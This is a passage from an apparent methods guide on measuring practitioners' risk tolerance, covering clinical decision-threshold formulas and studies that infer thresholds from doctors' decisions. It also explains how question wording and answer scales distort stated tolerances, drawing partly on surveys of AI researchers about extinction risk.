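| Delphi panel | First-round figures, then a negotiated one | Two or three rounds over weeks or months | A committee needs a figure its members can support |

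## Working out a tolerance from the decisions practitioners make

A doctor who keeps one patient in hospital and sends another home gives some evidence of the risk she accepts. Choice experiments collect such evidence by offering invented options that differ in several features at once. A simpler approach uses only a yes-or-no decision and a probability for each case. It works on both real and invented cases, but it requires a model of how risk leads to action.

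### The decision threshold

The usual model in medicine is one that the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975. A doctor has to decide whether to act without knowing whether the patient has the disease. Let *B* be the net benefit of acting on a true case, meaning how much better off a sick patient is than if the doctor had done nothing. Let *C* be the net harm of acting on a false one. If the probability of disease is *p*, acting changes the expected outcome by

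*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*.

The doctor should act when this is positive. It equals zero when

*p* = *C* / (*B* + *C*),

and this probability is the decision threshold. *The threshold model revisited* starts one step further back, with a separate value for each combination of sick or healthy and treated or untreated. *B* and *C* are differences between those values.

In the chest pain case, acting means keeping the patient in overnight. Suppose that, on a scale where a death counts as 1, a night in hospital is worth 0.20 to a patient who is about to have a major adverse cardiac event (MACE), such as a heart attack. For everyone else, it does 0.004 of harm through infections, falls and needless procedures. The threshold is 0.004 / (0.20 + 0.004), or about 2%. Out of 1,000 patients at that risk, 20 gain 0.20 each and 980 lose 0.004 each, so the total gain and the total loss are both about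 4.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *C*, so that ratio can be worked out from the threshold a doctor uses. A doctor who starts keeping patients in at a 1% risk is acting as if a missed case were 99 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital. The threshold is also sensitive to *C*, which is hard to measure. If the harm from a night in hospital were 0.008 instead of 0.004, the threshold would rise to 3.8%.

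### Adding a test

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a third option, ordering a test and following its result, which replaces the single threshold with two. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the test-treatment threshold, it is so likely that treatment would be justified even after a negative result.

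De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive both from the test's sensitivity (*Se*, the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (*Sp*, the share of healthy people it clears):

testing threshold = (1 − *Sp*)*C* / [(1 − *Sp*)*C* + *Se* × *B*]

test-treatment threshold = *Sp* × *C* / [*Sp* × *C* + (1 − *Se*)*B*]

With the same *B* and *C* and a test that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the doctor should send patients home untested below 0.44%, test them between 0.44% and 13.8%, and keep them in without testing above that. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 4.5, which raises a 0.44% risk to the original 2% threshold, and a negative result divides the odds by 8, which lowers a 13.8% risk to 2%.

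These formulas assume that the test is harmless and free, but a risky or expensive test is worth doing over a narrower range. The formulas also assume that the result is either positive or negative, although many tests give a reading on a scale. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this simplification leads to too little testing.

A researcher therefore has to know which decision the data describe. If the test's specificity rose to 95%, the testing threshold would fall from 0.44% to 0.11% without any change in the doctor's values, so a study of when doctors order tests partly measures how accurate the tests are.

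### From decisions back to a threshold

To run the model backwards, a researcher gives practitioners cases whose risk varies, records whether they act, and fits a curve relating the two. The usual curve is logistic. Its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of acting, changes in a straight line with risk or, when the risks span several orders of magnitude, with the logarithm of risk. Suppose the fitted line is

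logit = 4 + 2 × log₁₀(*p*).

| Risk of a MACE | Logit | Predicted share who keep the patient in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −2 | 12% |
| 0.5% | −0.6 | 35% |
| 1% | 0 | 50% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 65% |
| 10% | 2 | 88% |

The logit is zero at a risk of 1%, where practitioners are equally likely to act or not act. This risk is the estimated threshold. Its confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in both the intercept and the slope, and the cases should include risks above and below the threshold.

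A shallow curve like this one could mean that each doctor is inconsistent, or that consistent doctors have different thresholds. Researchers need several cases per doctor to tell which, so that they can fit a model that gives each doctor a separate threshold.

### Studies that used cases

Eisenberg and Hershey worked out thresholds for individual physicians in 1983. They described a patient, asked whether the physician would test, treat or do neither, then gave more information about the same patient and asked again, according to *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds* (Ebell, Locatelli and Senn, 2015). As in the threshold technique, a change in the answer places the threshold within a range.

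Young, Fried and colleagues (1987), in *Do cardiologists have higher thresholds for recommending coronary arteriography than family physicians?*, took a similar approach with 235 physicians, who gave their own probability estimates along with their recommendations about an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. An advantage of using the physician's own estimate is that the threshold then reflects the risk she believed she was facing.

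Such ranges are awkward to combine. Suppose three doctors have thresholds between 5% and 20%, 10% and 40%, and 15% and 30%. All three ranges overlap from 15% to 20%, but there is no statistical test for comparing groups by their overlaps. Young, Eisenberg and colleagues (1986), in *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions*, proposed averaging the midpoints instead, which gives 20% here and allows groups to be compared with ordinary statistical tests.

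In *A Method to Describe Physician Decision Thresholds*, Plasencia, Alderman and colleagues (1992) applied the later logistic method to 127 consecutive patients who had taken a treadmill test for coronary artery disease. A quarter of physicians diagnosed possible or definite disease at a probability of 24%, half at 54% and three quarters at 82%. Reporting only the 50% point would have hidden that spread. At the same probability of disease, physicians were also more likely to make a diagnosis if the patient smoked or had a positive treadmill result, so they were not responding to probability alone.

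Ebell and colleagues put the method online, where software could draw a new probability for each participant. They collected 915 decisions from 200 American and Swiss physicians. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, the testing threshold was 3.8% among the Americans and 0.7% among the Swiss, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.107). For influenza, the threshold was 4.5% among the Americans and 32% among the Swiss, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that this is because physicians in the two countries use rapid tests and antiviral drugs differently.

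Using criteria set in advance, they also discarded 37 decisions that conflicted with good practice, such as ruling out pneumonia at a stated probability of 60%. Some may have been misreadings, but discarding them also removes the most risk-tolerant answers, so a study of tolerance should report its results with and without them.

When a study states the probability, physicians don't have to estimate it, as they must in practice. Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, first asked 202 American clinicians for their own estimates. The testing threshold was 24%, about five times the earlier American figure, and 56% of the estimates were too high. The threshold may have been higher because "testing" now meant asking the patient to come to the office, which is more trouble than a rapid test on someone already there. Overestimation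 is a less likely explanation, because the threshold hardly moved (to 26%) once the clinicians had been told the calculated probability and a home test result.

### When derived and stated thresholds disagree

Tuberculosis is the clearest case for comparing the thresholds clinicians state with those researchers derive. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies that asked clinicians how likely the disease had to be before they would treat it, then calculated their own threshold from the harms and benefits of treatment.

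| Source of the threshold | Rwanda (28 people) | India, Pakistan and Bangladesh (242 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' direct answer | 52.5% | 25% |
| Calculated from clinicians' own estimates of harm and benefit | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Calculated from published estimates | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The clinicians' estimates of harms and benefits led to roughly the same thresholds as the published figures. The difference therefore arises when clinicians combine the harms and benefits into one number, not from ignorance of the facts. By the formula, a threshold of 52.5% means that treating a healthy person does slightly more harm than treating a sick person does good, which is hard to believe for a disease that often kills.

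Either the direct answers are poor measures of what clinicians would do, or the calculation leaves out things they care about, such as drug resistance, crowded clinics and regret at having harmed a healthy person. Including cost and regret raised the Rwandan figure to 11.9%, but the South Asian figure was 2.0%, so these two factors do not fully account for the difference between the direct answers and the calculation.

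In a 2017 study also included in the review, Boyles and colleagues derived thresholds from decisions about invented South African patients with HIV. Among hospital patients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the treatment threshold was 3.4% for those who were unstable and 79.6% for those who were stable. A clinician asked for a single threshold has to pick one kind of patient or average over very different ones. Because the studies also cover different populations, they can't show whether derived thresholds are more accurate than stated ones. That comparison would require the same clinicians to state a threshold and make decisions about the same patient.

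There is some direct evidence that physicians behave as though they have thresholds. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants cases of lung clots and leukaemia in which the benefit of treatment varied relative to its harm. More of them treated when the ratio was favourable, as the threshold model predicts, though the survey had told them the rule. A model that combined calculation with regret fitted their choices better than calculation alone. A threshold derived from decisions can therefore describe behaviour well but differ from the *C* / (*B* + *C*) that a researcher would compute from deaths and complications.

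### Records of real decisions

Hospital records cover real decisions, and far more of them than studies that use invented cases. *Higher Emergency Physician Chest Pain Hospitalization Rates* (Natsui, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,778 chest pain visits in 2016 and 2017 to 15 emergency departments in one Southern California health system. The 327 physicians admitted or kept for observation 14% of patients overall.

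| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' admission rates, as recorded | 1.5% | 68.9% |
| Physicians' admission rates, adjusted for patient mix | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days, as recorded | 0.82% | 1.70% |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days, adjusted | 1.29% | 1.33% |

*The last two rows compare the quarter of physicians who admitted least with the quarter who admitted most.*

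Before adjustment, the patients of high-admitting physicians did worse, which suggests those physicians saw sicker people. After adjustment, the outcomes were nearly identical, although admission rates still differed about fivefold between the extremes. Chance accounts for some of the spread, since a physician with the median caseload of 123 visits and a true admission rate of 14% could easily record a rate anywhere from 8% to 20%.

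A more recent comparison points the same way. *Impact of Emergency Clinician Admit Tendencies for Chest Pain*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that patients of high-admitting clinicians had 21% more heart tests within a week and 11% higher costs within a month, but about as many later admissions for heart attacks. The confidence interval for these admissions at 30 days runs from 17% fewer to 14% more, so a modest benefit remains possible. But Pharmacy Times' *Intensive Approach Improves Heart Attack Outcomes* describes a study of 158,295 Medicare patients in which those at hospitals that admitted more had fewer heart attacks and deaths. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, while the patients in the 2026 abstract averaged 48. Older patients may have more to gain from admission.

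None of these outcome rates is a tolerance. The California figures aren't miss rates either, because they cover all of a physician's patients, including those kept in. A miss rate, the share of patients sent home who turn out to have the condition, is an average over easy and hard cases. If a doctor sends home everyone with a risk of up to 2%, and those patients' risks are spread evenly from zero to 2%, her tolerance is 2% but her miss rate is only 1%.

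### Other reasons why admission rates differ

The spread in admission rates would measure differences in tolerance only if physicians judged risk equally well, saw similar patients and had the same options.

The most doubtful of these assumptions is that practitioners judge probabilities accurately. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them still in training. One scenario described a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal heart tracing and no risk factors. The median estimate of her chance of cardiac ischaemia (restricted blood flow to the heart) was 10%, while the evidence supported 1% to 4.4%. After a positive exercise test, the median estimate was 70%, while the evidence supported 2% to 11%. Estimates for pneumonia,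 breast cancer and urinary infection were also too high. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* also found overestimates among 414 doctors in Istanbul.

These errors bias the inferred tolerance. A doctor who tolerates a risk of *t* but estimates every risk at *m* times its true value acts when the true risk exceeds *t*/*m*. If she overestimates risks fourfold, her inferred tolerance is a quarter of her actual tolerance, so she looks more cautious than she is.

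The reported estimates may reflect worry as well as belief. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* treats probability and how bad an error would be as separate inputs to a decision, but a worried doctor may give a high probability because missing the disease would be terrible. Worry can't be the whole explanation, because Morgan and colleagues also found overestimates in a question that involved no patient. They asked about an unnamed disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is about 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

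Differences between patients are easier to account for, at least for tests. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) studied scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, across 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients. Doctors who scanned more found clots in a smaller share of their scans. This suggests that they had lower thresholds for scanning, because sicker patients should have made the share larger.

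Abaluck and colleagues' model estimates each doctor's threshold from the patients she only just decided to scan. If she scans everyone with a risk above 4%, about 4% of those borderline patients will have a clot. But if she thinks every risk is double its true value, her borderline patients will have half the risk she was willing to accept, and the model will underestimate her threshold. They also found that doctors misjudged some patients' risks more than others'. Doctors scanned patients with a history of prostate cancer no more often than others, though scans of those patients were over 50% more likely to find a clot.

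The same method is harder to apply to admissions. A researcher knows that a scan would have found no clots if nobody had ordered it. But a night in hospital may prevent a heart attack, so a low event rate among admitted patients could mean either that they didn't need admission or that admission helped them.

Doctors also work under different constraints. One may work where beds are scarce and another where patients can see a cardiologist the next morning, and some may admit for fear of being sued. *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* (Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues, 2024) linked questionnaires from 691 Massachusetts clinicians to 392,676 visits. Clinicians who scored higher on a general risk-taking scale admitted slightly less than their patients' characteristics predicted, but the correlation was only −0.09. Because the scale measures attitudes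 outside medicine, the weak correlation is a reason to distrust it as a proxy for clinical risk tolerance, not evidence that tolerance has little effect. Clinicians also did not behave as if they had one tolerance for every condition. Their tendencies to admit for heart complaints and for pneumonia scored only 0.17 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency.

### Data that would separate the explanations

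| Possible reason for a high admission rate | What to record |
|---|---|
| The doctor overestimates risk | Her own estimate, written down before she decides, and a risk calculated independently |
| Her patients are sicker | Enough history and test results to calculate each patient's risk, or a rota that assigns patients to doctors at random |
| Her options are limited | Free beds, access to follow-up, hospital rules and the patient's wishes at the time of the decision |
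| She tolerates less risk | Her decisions on written cases that state the risk and hold the other circumstances constant |

Researchers also need 30-day outcomes for the patients sent home, including those who went to a different hospital, to check that the calculated risks are right.

Suppose the records show that a doctor starts keeping patients in at a calculated risk of 0.5%, where the guideline allows 1%. If her own estimates for those borderline patients average 2%, her tolerance is 2%, twice what the guideline allows, even though the records make her look twice as strict. Researchers could check this by giving her written cases that state the risk, where she should also start keeping patients in at about 2%. If she does, an accurate risk calculator could lead her to send home patients whose risk is above the guideline's limit.

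## How the wording of the question and the answer scale change the result

A doctor can state different tolerances for the same risk if two questionnaires describe it differently. Most experiments on this effect measured something other than tolerance, such as probability estimates, choices between treatments or reports of everyday behaviour. Questionnaire writers can use these experiments to identify possible problems, but they can learn how much a stated tolerance would change only by testing their own questions.

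### What the question describes

Small differences in how a question defines an event can change the answers a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in California, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation group had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The researchers do not know what caused the difference.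 These answers are estimates of dates, but a loosely defined harm can also distort answers about how much risk people accept.

Suppose a doctor accepts a policy under which, out of every 1,000 chest pain patients she sends home, 5 die or have a heart attack within 30 days and another 10 need a procedure to open a blocked artery. Asked what rate of major adverse cardiac events (MACE) she accepts, she will answer 0.5% if she counts only deaths and heart attacks, and 1.5% if she also counts the procedures. Her recorded tolerance is three times as high under the second definition, even though she is accepting the same policy.

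The question "What chance of collapse is acceptable?" is ambiguous because it doesn't state a time period. An engineer who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse per year accepts about a 1 in 200 chance over a building's 50-year life, and could reasonably give either figure.

If a question doesn't mention what people would have to give up for lower risk, respondents can ask for more safety without considering the trade-off. The AI Impacts survey weakly suggests this effect. When asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, 70% of 1,329 researchers chose "more" or "much more", but the question didn't mention anything society would have to give up. Another question described the problem that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. More than half of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important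 in the field, but they did not generally think that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. The comparison is imperfect because the two questions cover different subjects, and both ask about priorities rather than acceptable levels of risk.

To measure how much risk people will tolerate, the researcher should describe the safer alternative and what it would require. The 1978 study of League of Women Voters members described what safety would require only in general terms. A study of practitioners can name specifics, such as a hospital bed for the night or £2 million of extra steel.

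Respondents also need to know whether they are answering as professionals or as the people exposed to the risk. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* shows how to vary the role while keeping the numbers the same. Participants chose between two cancer treatments, some deciding for themselves and others advising a patient. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 50 survive the operation and 40 are alive five years later. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment and 20 are alive five years later. A researcher who randomly assigns practitioners to the two roles can measure how much the role affects the level of risk they say they accept.

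### How the question presents the risk

Framing means describing the same facts in different terms. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and Sox, 1982) reports the classic medical experiment. The researchers presented the results of surgery and radiation for lung cancer to 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. *Flipping Patients and Frames* explains that surgery had the advantage over five years but a larger immediate risk. Some respondents read the chances of living and others the chances of dying.

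In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive to people who read the chances of living than to people who read the chances of dying. Physicians can easily convert one figure into the other, but the wording still changed their choices. Surgery was also more attractive when the researchers named the treatments and when they gave life expectancies instead of probabilities.

The respondents chose a treatment rather than stating a limit, and even the physicians imagined that they were the patient. The result is therefore a reason to test for framing in a study of professional tolerance, but it does not predict the size of the effect. A framing effect could arise because a doctor asked for the lowest acceptable chance of avoiding a MACE may see little difference between 99% and 98%, although 98% allows twice as many events. Researchers can state both the chance of a MACE and the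 chance of avoiding one, much as one version of the cancer question in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* gave the numbers of lives saved and lost.

Number formats can also mislead, because many people judge a "1 in X" risk by the size of X. To them, 1 in 700 can look larger than 1 in 500. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), drawing on work by Woloshin and colleagues (2000), advises against comparing such figures when their denominators differ. With a common denominator, the two risks are about 14 and 20 in 10,000, so it is clear which is larger. Counts per 10,000 also avoid the decimals that percentages need for risks below 1%.

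The format of a question can greatly change estimates. In 2023, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

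The follow-up added examples and changed the answer format at the same time, and either or both may have lowered the answers. One example was a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. The format could matter because people tend to see percentages in election forecasts and "1 in X" in connection with lotteries. Randomly assigning respondents to four groups, with and without examples in each format, would separate the two explanations. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the AI Impacts survey, accept that AI researchers might show some version of the effect, though the researchers' quantitative training could protect them.

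People whose estimate can fall that far probably had no settled estimate. Many practitioners may likewise have no settled tolerance when a researcher asks for one. Published thresholds are also often around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, where percentages are most awkward to use.

Answers can also stay nearly the same when the number of victims changes. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. The study measured willingness to pay to save birds, but the same insensitivity to numbers could affect the risk levels people say they accept. An engineer who accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for an accident that kills one person, and the same chance for one that kills 100, accepts a hundred times as many expected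 deaths in the second case. She may have a reason, or she may have pictured "a fatal accident" both times and ignored the number of deaths.

### The answer scale

Respondents also use the list of options to infer what the researcher expects. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues reported two experiments on television viewing in *Response scales*, one with 132 adults and one with 79 employees. Some people chose from options ranging from "up to half an hour" a day to "more than two and a half hours", and others from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". People given the lower range reported watching less television and also thought the average person watched less.

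Schwarz (1991) explains that respondents assume the researcher built the scale from knowledge of the real world, so they take the middle options as typical and the ends as extreme. Respondents also assume they have to choose from the options offered, which Schwarz (1990) discusses as "question constraint".

These were reports of behaviour, which has a true value whatever the scale. The scale may more easily shift a tolerance that a doctor forms on the spot. If the options are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, a doctor who has never thought of a number but wants to seem normal will be drawn to the middle option, 1%. If they are 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, she will be drawn to 0.1%. The same concern applies to the eight-option question about chest pain that researchers have asked emergency physicians. Giving two random halves of the sample different lists would show how much the range affects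 the answers.

Wide answer ranges can hide differences between small probabilities, which matter most when comparing answers with safety standards. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a talk at Harvard University one of AI Impacts' extinction questions, but replaced the open answer with seven ranges. The lowest was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". People who put the risk at 1 in 25 and at 1 in 25 million would both choose that range, and the analysis would treat both answers as 2.5%. The scale therefore cannot show whether an answer in the lowest range is above or below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

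Before the talk, the median answer among 89 audience members was in the 40–60% range, while AI Impacts' median for the original question was 5%. The scale is only one possible reason for the difference. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the danger, more than two years had passed, and Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

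Anchoring is the tendency of answers to stay near a number that the respondent has just seen. There is some evidence of anchoring in stated risk tolerances, but none from a clean experiment. Starting points may have influenced answers in the arthritis and warfarin studies. A comparison can also be an anchor, such as the one with aviation in an Australian survey about AI. Randomizing the starting point takes no extra effort and lets the analyst check whether people who started at a higher number also gave higher final answers.

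The result also depends on which number the researcher fixes. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would reach various milestones. They gave half of their respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the number of years until each. They gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. Respondents put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The researchers do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. Researchers using the threshold technique must similarly choose whether to fix the benefit or the risk.

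An answer of 50% can mean "as likely as not" or "I have no idea". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, tries to prevent this confusion with instructions that define 0% as certain not to happen, 50% as equally likely to happen or not, and 100% as certain to happen. This helps people who use percentages loosely, but people with no opinion also need a "don't know" box. Without one, 10 engineers in a sample of 100 might answer 50% because they don't know. If the other 90 answer 1%, the mean is 5.9%, though the median is still 1%.

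An answer of zero to a tolerance question can also mean several things. It may be a protest, a sincere refusal of any risk, or a small risk such as 1 in 10,000 rounded down. The respondent may also have misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues suspected this in one part of the AI Impacts survey, about the causes of progress in AI, where they found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. A short follow-up question after every zero would distinguish these cases, and the researcher should report the results with and without the protests.

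An ordinary line from 0 to 100% is close to useless for very small risks, because on a line 10 centimetres long, 1 in 1,000 is a tenth of a millimetre from the end. Such lines can also be unhelpful for larger probabilities. According to *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts marked probabilities for a model of oesophageal cancer on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1, and felt that it gave them very little guidance. When they put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them to look good.

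A logarithmic scale gives the same length to each factor of ten, so the range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000,000 fills a 10-centimetre line in five steps of 2 centimetres. One drawback is that the scale cannot include zero, which needs a separate box. Another is that its midpoint is about 1 in 3,000, which some respondents will read as the normal answer if Schwarz's account holds here. Averages should use the same scale. For two tolerances of 1% and 0.01%, the ordinary mean is about 0.5%, which barely reflects the stricter person's answer, while the geometric mean is 0.1%.

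### A split-ballot test on AI researchers

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different wordings of one question. AI Impacts did this with its question about human extinction:

1. What is the chance that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction, or an equally severe and lasting loss of human power?
2. The same, except that the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
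3. The first wording with "within the next 100 years" added.

Each person answered one of these. Almost everyone also answered a broader question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better than people and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Wording | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
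|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2. Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 3. Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A small shift in the answers doubled the median from 5% to 10%. The share of people who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but because many people answer in round numbers, the median jumped from 5% to 10% once that share passed half.

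Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the mean estimate for losing control was 3.2 points higher, with a margin of error of about ±2.3 points (calculated from the published standard deviations), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, but the margin of error was ±2.1 points, so the limit may have had no effect.

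The largest difference is between these questions and the broader one, for which the mean was only 9%. That mean should be higher than the others, if anything, because "extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and the question is conditional on very capable machines existing. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one.

Wording doesn't always affect the answers. In the question about priorities, half of the 2023 respondents read an additional example of safety research, on bias in AI systems. Their answers were similar to the other half's (p = 0.56).

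All of these extinction answers are estimates of how likely extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance at 10% may think no one should accept a chance above 1 in a million.

### The dispute over the survey's framing

Criticism began soon after the results appeared in January 2024. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers believe existential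 risk is a concern.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the survey's framing undermines the value of its findings because it treats AI researchers as if their special knowledge let them predict the future. They say that asking for a probability of catastrophe reveals little about the researchers' diversity or uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. In their own survey, in the summer of 2024, they asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

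The two results are compatible, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which she may consider certain. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) were separate categories, though AI Impacts' extinction questions also covered severe disempowerment.

AI Impacts had answered earlier critics in October 2025, in a reply that O'Donovan and colleagues cite in a footnote. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that test respondents talked through the questions aloud before the survey began, and that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The different extinction wordings produced similar medians. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of very advanced AI, so a group of people already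 interested in the subject and worried about it can't have produced it. Grace defends asking researchers for forecasts on the grounds that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway. She concedes that answers vary with framing, and that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind.

This is good evidence against the claim that one loaded wording produced the 5%. The complaint about diversity also seems overstated, since answers to the first extinction question varied widely and 1,345 respondents rated their concern about eleven different scenarios. Misinformation also ranked highest there, with 86% considering it a substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that a probability doesn't show what researchers worry about most.

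All four wordings asked for percentages, so the answer format remains a problem. Grace doubts that people who answer "5%" mean something far smaller. She argues that someone who believed the risk was 1 in a million, but felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Her argument addresses rounding, but not people who had no definite belief until the percentage format suggested one. A future survey could measure the effect of the format by having half of the respondents answer in the form "1 in X", without examples.

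### Rewriting a poor question

Here is a question of a common type:

> What level of risk is acceptable when discharging patients with chest pain? 0% / 1% / 2% / 5% / 10%

A better version is much longer:

> You are the doctor responsible for a 55-year-old woman with chest pain. Her heart tracing and first blood test are normal. You can send her home with a clinic appointment in three days, or keep her in hospital overnight. A night in hospital would prevent about half of the heart attacks and cardiac deaths that would otherwise happen in the next 30 days. It would also take up a bed that other patients are waiting for, and about 40 in 10,000 patients come to some harm from the stay, such as a fall or an infection. If you sent home 10,000 patients like her, what is the largest number who could have a heart attack or die of a heart problem within 30 days for you still to send her home? Your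 answer can be ____ in 10,000, "I would keep her in however small the risk", "I don't know" or "I object to setting a number".

After the doctor enters a number, such as 50 in 10,000, the screen shows it in other forms: "That is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The other 9,950 patients would have no such event." She can then change her answer.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Risk" is now a heart attack or cardiac death within 30 days | Otherwise each doctor chooses her own harm and period |
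| The respondent is the responsible doctor | Some would otherwise answer as if they were the patient |
| The alternative has a stated benefit and cost | If safety is free, zero is the obvious answer |
| The answer is a count out of 10,000 | Doctors can give risks below 1% without decimals |
| A blank replaces the five options | The list had nothing between 0% and 1%, and its middle option might have looked like the normal answer |
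| The screen repeats the answer in other forms | Doctors can catch slips, and they see the patients who stay well as well as those harmed |
| Refusal, ignorance and objection have separate boxes | A zero or a 50% could otherwise mean any of them |

In the new version, the figure of 40 in 10,000 is meant to inform the decision, but it may also act as an anchor. Changing it to 80 would not test this fairly, because a doctor who learns that hospital is more dangerous has a good reason to accept more risk at home. Half of the pilot sample could instead read "4 in 1,000", which states the same risk with a different number.

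### Testing the question before using it

The first step is cognitive interviews, in which ten or fifteen practitioners think aloud as they answer the draft, and the interviewer listens for assumptions that the question should have ruled out. For example, a doctor who says "she'd sue me" is considering her own legal risk, and one who says "I'd just repeat the blood test" has found an option that the writer forgot. Ten or fifteen interviews are too few to show how common a misunderstanding is.

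A split-ballot pilot can measure the effect of the choices that remain in doubt, such as whether respondents fill in a blank or pick from a list, or whether the question describes survival or death. The number of people needed depends on how widely answers vary. If answers typically lie within a factor of five of the average, which is a standard deviation of 0.7 on a scale of powers of ten, about 85 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in average tolerance. If the whole profession has only 100 members, the researcher can ask everyone both versions a few weeks apart, in random order.

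The next check tests whether the risk people accept depends on the severity of the outcome. One random group answers about heart attacks and cardiac deaths, and another about palpitations that pass without treatment. If both groups give about the same number, the question is measuring a general feeling about risk, or a habit of writing "1%". For engineers, the two questions could be about one death and 100 deaths. Using separate groups is a harder test than asking one person both questions, because someone who sees both will notice that the answers ought to differ.

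Some respondents should answer again after two to four weeks. Researchers should report both the average change and how many people crossed the published threshold, since even a small change can move someone who was close to it to the other side. They should also check whether answers tended to move in the same direction, as they did when they fell in the lung cancer study. If the first interview changed people's minds, researchers can't simply treat either answer as the correct one.

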